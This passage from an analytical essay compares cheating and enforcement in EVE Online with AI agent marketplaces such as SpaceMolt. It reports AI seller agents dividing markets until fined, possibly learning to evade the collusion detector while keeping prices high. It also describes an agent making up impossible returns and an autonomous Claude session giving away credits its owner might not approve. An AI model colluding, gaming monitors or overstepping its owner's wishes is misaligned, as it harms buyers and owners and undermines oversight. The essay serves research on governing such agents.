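The smallest fine is 35 percent of 1,800, or 630. It outweighs the gain of 356 if the program catches at least 56 percent of offences. With the largest fine, which is the full 1,800, the program needs to catch 20 percent.

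The threat of punishment alone did not stop the firms in most runs. The program took action in 81 of the 90, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and suspending firms 12 times. The agents seem to have needed punishment, or at least warnings, before they changed course.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the messages that came with them. Each round, firms under enforcement received a notice describing their status and how to improve it, while the written ban never changed. A fourth version with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

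How much buyers gained is also unclear. The program punished roughly the same patterns that the researchers used to measure success, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high. The ungoverned firms may not even have been overcharging. Their combined profit averaged 79,829 a run, about what two competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms would have made more by competing. In the 50-round experiment that this one was built to replicate, agents often produced more than a monopolist would, which keeps prices down. Enforcement clearly stopped the firms from dividing the market, but lower prices would be better evidence that it helped buyers.

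### Leniency, audits and replaceable agents

Fines work only if someone detects the offence, and secret agreements are harder to spot than a divided market. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys how governments deal with this problem and suggests equivalents for AI agents, but does not test them.

Leniency policies reward the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, one of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

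To see how this works, suppose two sellers each expect another 100 in profit from their agreement. They have a 20 percent chance of getting caught and paying a fine of 300. If both stay silent, each can expect 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 40. A seller that confesses first pays nothing but ends the agreement, so it gets 0. Neither has a reason to confess as long as it trusts the other. But a seller that stays silent while the other confesses loses 300. If *r* is the probability that the other is about to confess, confessing first is better when

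300*r* > 40(1 − *r*)

This is true once *r* exceeds about 12 percent, so even slight distrust can break up the agreement.

CCP has treated informers inconsistently. It banned Kugutsumen, who exposed misconduct by a CCP employee, but in 2012 it left the loyalty-point manipulators' accounts in good standing because they had reported the flaw. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents could abuse leniency by filing false reports against competitors, or by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that has learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement may also not recognize that it has anything to confess.

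Audits can uncover collusion even when no one confesses. Idowu and colleagues propose that marketplaces record agents' messages, trades and use of memory, and audit some of them at random so that agents cannot predict when they are being watched. An auditor could also replay a market with the messages removed to see whether high prices persist. Their proposal would also separate the people who set the thresholds for detecting collusion from those who train agents to perform well. CCP's internal affairs unit had full access to the logs but was not independent in this way.

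The survey also describes several obstacles. Agents trained on similar data may behave alike without coordinating, and some coordination benefits everyone, so it can be hard to tell what to punish. Agents may learn to avoid whatever the detector looks for. It may also be unclear whether the model's developer, the agent's owner or the marketplace is responsible.

The most serious obstacle to enforcing a marketplace's rules is that an owner can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy under a new name. Idowu and colleagues ask when a changed model becomes a new one. As with discarded seller accounts, a marketplace can avoid the question by making the owner pay the penalty, whichever model they use.

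### Who will enforce the rules in AI marketplaces

Advisory councils in AI marketplaces should produce results like those of EVE's council. Operators will accept suggestions that cost them little, but they will make expensive concessions mainly when many customers are leaving or threatening to. That threat is weak if owners cannot take their agents' ratings and customers to another marketplace, so a council there should achieve less. This prediction is wrong if councils win expensive changes just as often where leaving is hard.

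Elections among AI agents will be easier to capture than EVE's if each account has a vote and accounts are free. Winning a seat in EVE takes $40,000 worth of subscriptions, but with free accounts the same number of votes would cost almost nothing, and the owners with the most agents should win. Giving one vote to each verified owner would prevent this. Large owners could still organise their supporters, so a transferable vote would also help.

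The greater risk is that an operator has a stake in the cases it judges. Some operators will run their own AI sellers or depend on a few large customers for most of their fees. If such an operator alone judges breaches, it will probably punish its own agents and largest customers more lightly than others for the same offence. As in the t20 affair, the evidence will often already be in the operator's logs. An outside auditor with access to those logs could compare the penalties, and the prediction is wrong if penalties for the same offence are equally severe.

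A version of the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built could test whether AI judges have the same weakness. An AI model would replace the program that decides on fines, and in half the runs its instructions would say that its owner receives a share of one firm's profits. If the model fines that firm as often as the other for the same behaviour, a financial stake matters less to AI judges than CCP's leniency towards its own employee suggests.

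## AI agents in persistent game worlds, and how they differ from human players

Most experiments on AI traders end after a fixed number of rounds, with the same participants throughout. In a persistent game world, agents can build up property for months, and their owners can add or withdraw accounts at any time. Such worlds resemble EVE Online more than laboratory markets do. SpaceMolt, the game where AI carriers earn the right to haul more valuable cargo, has published regular reports on its economy since February 2026.

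### How SpaceMolt works

Ian Langworth built SpaceMolt with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and opened it on 31 January 2026. In a blog post, Langworth admitted to reading none of its 59,000 lines of code. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026) describes SpaceMolt as borrowing much of its design from EVE Online. Agents send one text command every ten seconds to mine, trade and fight across 505 star systems. Five empires police their central systems, and the space between them is lawless. Agents can form factions with treasuries and ranks, like EVE's corporations.

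Every agent in SpaceMolt has a human owner. SpaceMolt instructs each new agent to ask its owner which style of play to adopt, such as trader, explorer or pirate, and invites owners to run as many agents as they like. According to SpaceMolt, the game's currency, the credit, has no real-world value, so events in the game show how agents behave when only game property is at stake.

Agents hardly traded at first, because both sides had to dock at the same station at the same time. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) describes an exchange that opened on 13 February, where agents can leave orders for others to fill. Each station also got a manager, a simple program with a million credits to spend on what the station needed. The first managers kept bidding for alloys that nobody could make yet, until 80 percent of the stations' assets were stuck in those orders. The developers then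 had managers halve any order that stayed unfilled for too long.

The table combines figures from that post with those in SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) and *Month Two* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Registered accounts | Factions | Credits in circulation | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 2,304 | 41 | 180 million | About 90% |
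| 20 March | Over 3,400 | 86 | Over 700 million | 83% |
| 13 April | Over 4,700 | Over 90 | Over 1.1 billion | 89% |

The developers generated the March and April posts with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. They took the totals from the game's own data, but said they could not verify every anecdote about particular agents. The totals also need to be read with care. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026), published the day before the date in the table's first row, put the credits in circulation at only 28.8 million, perhaps because it left out money in storage and open orders.

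### Riches, monopolies and invented returns

Counting only credits, the average account in the richest tenth held about 2 million in April, while the average account outside it held about 28,000. The developers compared this to EVE Online, where wealth is also concentrated. But one player can own many accounts. A player called Brocktree ran about 200 agents and passed everything they mined or made through a single one, according to an interview in SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026). Nearly all of his agents would look poor even if he were rich, so the figures partly reflect how owners spread their property across accounts.

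Owners also pay for agents of very different ability. In February, agents running on large commercial models such as Claude, Gemini and Grok formed the factions and negotiated the deals, while agents on small models running on home computers mostly mined and sold ore.

One agent won a monopoly on dark matter that month by being the first to finish a quest the developers had created. The quest was to build a machine that extracts dark matter, and building it required rare materials from all five empires. The agent became the game's third-richest player. It did not need allies to get the materials, because other agents put every ore they mined up for sale, even when they might have done better to hoard it.

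A faction called NZOA tried to corner copper and failed. It stockpiled over 17,000 units, but its leader went offline for 25 days, and the agent that took over could not keep the plan going. The leader must have left by 23 February, only ten days after the exchange opened. The plan would probably have failed anyway. The stockpile was worth about 85,000 credits at roughly 5 credits a unit, the price in one sale that PC Gamer recorded, and other agents could go on mining copper. NZOA lacked the protection that the dark-matter monopolist and EVE's technetium cartel had, which was that rivals could not easily start producing.

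Another faction leader, VaxThorne II, promised recruits "314k CR/hr passive income by Week 7". The developers think the agent made this up by projecting early mining profits into the future. A hundred recruits earning that much would have made about 750 million credits a day, more than all the money in the game. The creator of Currin Trading knew that the returns he promised were impossible, but there is no report that VaxThorne II meant to cheat anyone or took deposits. An AI fund manager could make the same error in good faith and still be unable to pay its depositors.

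### Fleets, rescuers and a silent raider

The Kurarin fleet had over 100 automated miners and traders, all with one owner. In March, dozens destroyed themselves in coordinated waves. The developers worked out that the game gave free parts to anyone who respawned, and that the owner was collecting them. After the developers removed this reward, the owner had the agents kill each other to gain combat experience. Five EVE players had done much the same in 2012, when they destroyed their own cargo for loyalty points because, as in the Kurarin case, the reward was worth more than what they lost.

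The owner withdrew the fleet the following month, and recorded activity across the game fell by 56 percent overnight. The fleet made up about 2 percent of registered accounts, but a larger share of the accounts online. CCP had seen a similar effect on EVE's servers when it banned bots in 2009.

Agents in SpaceMolt also rescued each other, often without payment. An agent that runs out of fuel in a remote system cannot leave. The developers first let stranded agents offer a paid rescue mission, but rescuers delivered fuel and left without collecting the reward. The developers then dropped the payment and sent distress calls to any agent within a few jumps, which worked better. A faction called End of Line began to specialise in rescue, which the developers had not planned, and had logged more than 1,500 requests by March. The developers also programmed computer-controlled pirates to send fake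 calls under the names of real players, and wrote that rescuers "still fall for it every time".

Serious violence came later. Agents first built their own stations in July (SpaceMolt, *The Site Got a Console. The Galaxy Got Bigger*, 2026). In August, an agent called AetherWraith, which had never sent anyone a message, wrecked one belonging to the faction Ironlight Combine. Over the next 23 hours, Ironlight committed 196.6 million credits to weapons, warship licences and supplies, about 16 times its recent rate (SpaceMolt, *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved*, 2026).

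Ironlight bought up the cheap steel plate and moved on to the expensive offers, which more than doubled the average price, although everyone else paid about the same as before. A marketplace that paid agents according to average prices would have overvalued steel that day, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the price.

### Plans for agents in RuneScape and EVE Online

Hobbyists have also put AI agents into copies of RuneScape. One project, rs-sdk, uses an unofficial emulator of the 2004 game, separate from Jagex's servers. Its agents write programs to train skills and finish quests. When rs-sdk came out, its developer was still considering whether to add a chat channel, so the project offers little evidence about fraud or cartels.

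*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plans for research in EVE Online, in partnership with Fenris Creations, formerly CCP. The work begins in an offline copy of the game, then moves to EVE Frontier to study how people and agents can share a world. The partners will consider bringing agents into the live versions of EVE Online and the shooter EVE Vanguard only once the agents' abilities are mature. They want agents that keep learning, remember far more than current models can process at once, plan over months or years, and handle negotiation and competition.

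The partnership has already produced a feature that uses Google's Gemini model to give new EVE players advice drawn from other players' answers. Moufarek and Bolton report no results on how agents trade or treat each other. Kaser (2026) reports in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* that Fenris announced job cuts on 30 November 2026, mainly affecting Frontier and Vanguard. All three games continue, and Frontier is moving to an open beta, but the cuts could slow the second stage of the research.

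Agents in the offline copy would face the same rules as EVE's human players, so it could provide a comparison that SpaceMolt cannot. The researchers would have to give the agents separate goals and leave them free to rob each other, because agents that all worked towards one goal would have no reason to steal.

### Are societies of agents comparable to human ones?

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study these societies in their own right, not as simulations of human ones. It sets four requirements for a society of agents: each agent pursues its own goal, or its owner's, even when that conflicts with the goals of others; the agents live under shared rules; they make their own decisions; and many of them interact over a long time. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system meets all four. If agents only carry out scripts,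 the society is one of the people who operate them.

SpaceMolt contains both kinds of agent. Brocktree makes every decision for his fleet. He tried several times to hand the planning to an agent, but it could not cope. By contrast, SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* describes a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 that runs 154 ships without human control. Claude wrote the fleet's code itself and reached eighth place in the game's wealth ranking. The record of human players should predict the behavior of Brocktree's fleet better than that of Claude's, because a human still chooses what Brocktree's fleet does.

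One objection to Lee and colleagues' argument is that rules and incentives constrain people and agents alike. Nobody can keep copper expensive while outsiders are free to mine more of it, and any owner who notices a reward for destroying their own property will be tempted to collect it. Lee and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a platform's rules to affect how safely its agents behave.

Incentives help predict which frauds and cartels can be profitable. They are less useful for predicting how often these happen, because agents sometimes ignore incentives. In SpaceMolt, rescuers left their rewards uncollected, and miners sold ore they could have hoarded. Predicting how often agents will exploit an opportunity therefore requires looking at how they differ from human players.

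### Copies of one model

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared AI traders directly with people. Participants traded shares in a single asset over 30 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round, while cash earned 5 percent interest, and the researchers bought back every share for 14 at the end. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, using 20 copies of the same model in each AI market.

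Error here is the squared gap between the price and the true value of 14, averaged over the rounds. It was 430 for the average price in the human markets, 26 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the models, and 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 21, about 5 and less than 1. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. When all six models traded together, one market in three still produced a noticeable bubble.

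These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they may have recognised a famous experiment. The instructions also stated what each share would be worth at the end, whereas EBANK's depositors had no such figure for their bank. Bubbles should therefore be less likely among AI traders when an asset has a known value, but the experiment doesn't show whether Ponzi schemes would attract AI traders less than they attracted EVE's players.

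In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies of one model did well in games that rewarded them for choosing the same action, but many did badly when they had to choose different actions. Copies that sell the same product should therefore find it easier to settle on a common price than to take turns or divide up customers. Sellers with different costs have an obvious way to divide a market, as the firms in the *Institutional AI* experiment did.

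A model can also act differently when it knows it is dealing with a copy of itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports on a game in which models repeatedly chose how much to pay into a shared fund. When told that they were playing against themselves, most models gave less if their instructions stressed the common good and more if their instructions were selfish. Many commercial sellers will have selfish instructions, so a cartel is more likely among copies that recognise each other. However, sellers may find it hard to judge how alike they are. In early trials for *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers gave models a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, and the models interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways.

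Shared habits also give an attacker an advantage. Brocktree's miners all rushed to help any neighbour under attack. AetherWraith exploited this and destroyed a quarter of the fleet in two hours. Brocktree could change the rule once he understood the problem, but copies of a model may share weaknesses that their owners don't know about. A confidence trick that works on one copy could work on thousands the same day, so large simultaneous losses are more likely than they were among EVE's players.

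### Training to be helpful

SpaceMolt had little crime early on. By 18 February, only one agent, VoidBlade, had destroyed other players' ships, 12 in all. PC Gamer saw no piracy or infiltration, though the game allowed both, and found the agents generally helpful and willing to share knowledge. The developers attributed the peace partly to "sycophantic models", meaning models that try too hard to please.

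A model's willingness to cooperate can depend on its partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Anthropic's leading models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and did so far less often with one that always cheated. Most models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

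An agent that nobody has told to cheat should therefore steal less often than an EVE player in the same position, but it is more likely to lose its owner's money to someone who asks for help. The fake distress calls worked for this reason, as did many of the discount requests in Project Vend. The session that ran 154 ships gave away 500,000 credits to other agents in one week. A developer had set it up to build and run a fleet, and an owner who wanted a profit might not have approved of the gifts.

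Helpfulness has an unclear effect on cartels. Sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept a rival's proposal to fix prices. But it may also give a discount to a customer who complains, which would undercut the fixed price.

### Short memories

Models begin each session with no memory of the last unless someone has saved it for them. One agent, called GentleCorsair, introduces itself to the community in nearly the same way at the start of every session, and the other agents reply cheerfully each time, as if they had never met. Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, points out that SIMA 2, DeepMind's game-playing agent, remembers only a short stretch of interaction because DeepMind limits how much it reads at once to keep its responses fast.

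Language models can also be slower than people to adapt when a partner changes strategy, as *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found by replacing one player's strategy halfway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This could make AI agents more vulnerable to frauds that pay promptly at first, as Currin Trading did, and to trusted officers who change sides.

A fraudster should therefore find it easier to repeat a trick on the same agent, or to betray an agent that has come to rely on the fraudster. A theft that takes ten months to prepare, like the Guiding Hand's, is less likely to be an agent's own idea, because the agent would have to keep the plan in its notes, where its owner might read it. A human owner could still direct such a theft from outside.

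Saved records could reverse some of this, because an agent with a searchable history of every past deal would remember a cheat better than any player could. The effect on cartels is unclear. Members must remember a breach to punish it, but if their records are perfect, they might never forgive an accidental one.

### Cheap accounts and expensive thinking

SpaceMolt accounts are free, but running an agent that reasons about every move costs money. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* puts the cost of the models' output at about $520, or $4.80 per agent per hour. At that rate, one agent playing nonstop would cost about $3,500 a month, more than a hundred times the price of an EVE subscription. Costs vary greatly by model and task, but an owner who wants hundreds of agents has good reason to economise.

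Owners in SpaceMolt do this with scripts. Brocktree advises beginners that "scripts are cheaper than tokens". According to the June interview in SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026), a trader called CoinAnole runs two characters almost entirely with ordinary programs and uses a model only when something crashes. One character flies ahead to check prices, because a station that seems to offer 100 items for 1 credit each may have only one at that price and the other 99 at 1,000.

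A large fraud will probably work the same way, with a capable model writing the messages while scripts run most of the accounts. Suppose a fraction *f* of owners are dishonest and each runs *m* accounts, while every honest owner runs one. Dishonest owners then control

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*)

of all accounts. If 1 percent of owners are dishonest and each runs 100 accounts, they control half the market. The average owner may be honest and the average model helpful, but neither fact protects a customer who picks a seller at random.

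Such an owner may also be hard to spot. Brocktree, who has not been accused of fraud, studied other players to avoid their attention and believed any one of them could name at most five of his 200 agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one malicious actor was behind most of the hidden instructions researchers found in posts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Fake reviews, captured elections and fraud through false identities all become more likely than in EVE, where running many accounts at once costs money.

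### Owners' aims and the pleasure of betrayal

Many EVE players attack or betray others for fun or out of a grudge, and some, like the suicide gankers, accept a loss to do it. There is no good evidence that AI agents enjoy treachery, so agents that companies run for profit should be less likely to betray others when doing so loses them money.

People who run agents for fun can bring their own motives. A SpaceMolt owner can choose piracy at the start. Asked what he would change about the game, Brocktree said he would "bring great honor to my goonswarm ancestors" by devastating lawless space. It is therefore unclear whether destructive behaviour will be rarer in a hobbyists' world than it was in EVE. AetherWraith attacked others for months without explanation, and its raids could reflect its owner's tastes, its instructions or behaviour the model developed without being told to.

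Human feelings also held some players back, such as Chribba and, to a degree, the creator of Currin Trading, who had written to each of his victims personally. An owner whose agents do all the talking may never learn a victim's name, which makes a profitable fraud more likely to continue until the money runs out. The agent's training could substitute for the owner's conscience, unless the owner has chosen a model without such training.

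### What punishment does to an agent

An EVE player who is permanently banned loses friends, a reputation and years of work, while a banned agent loses access to a game it may not remember playing, and its owner can start another copy. Agents' owners in SpaceMolt do not seem to rely on punishment. When an agent belonging to a player called hiver destroyed a new cargo ship, hiver hid the self-destruct command from the agent.

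Fines can still influence an agent instructed to make money. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, they greatly reduced market division, although the firms' agents had no personal use for profit. Each penalty could affect the agents only if they read about it, so someone had to keep that information available to them. A fine that arrives after an agent has finished its task doesn't affect the agent, but it may lead the owner to change the instructions.

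Bans are therefore less likely to stop agents than players from committing fraud with disposable accounts. Collateral should work about as well as it did in EVE, because the agent's owner loses property regardless of what the agent feels. Removing a permission should work better on agents than on people, who may resent losing a position and look for another way to cause harm.

SpaceMolt could test this on its freight carriers. For half of the owners, three failed deliveries in a day would suspend only the account that failed, as they do now. For the other half, they would suspend every account with the same owner. If punishment works mainly through owners, the second group should fail less often, with the largest drop among owners with large fleets. If both groups fail equally often, either the owners do not care about lost freight work or the failures come from mistakes that no penalty can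 prevent.
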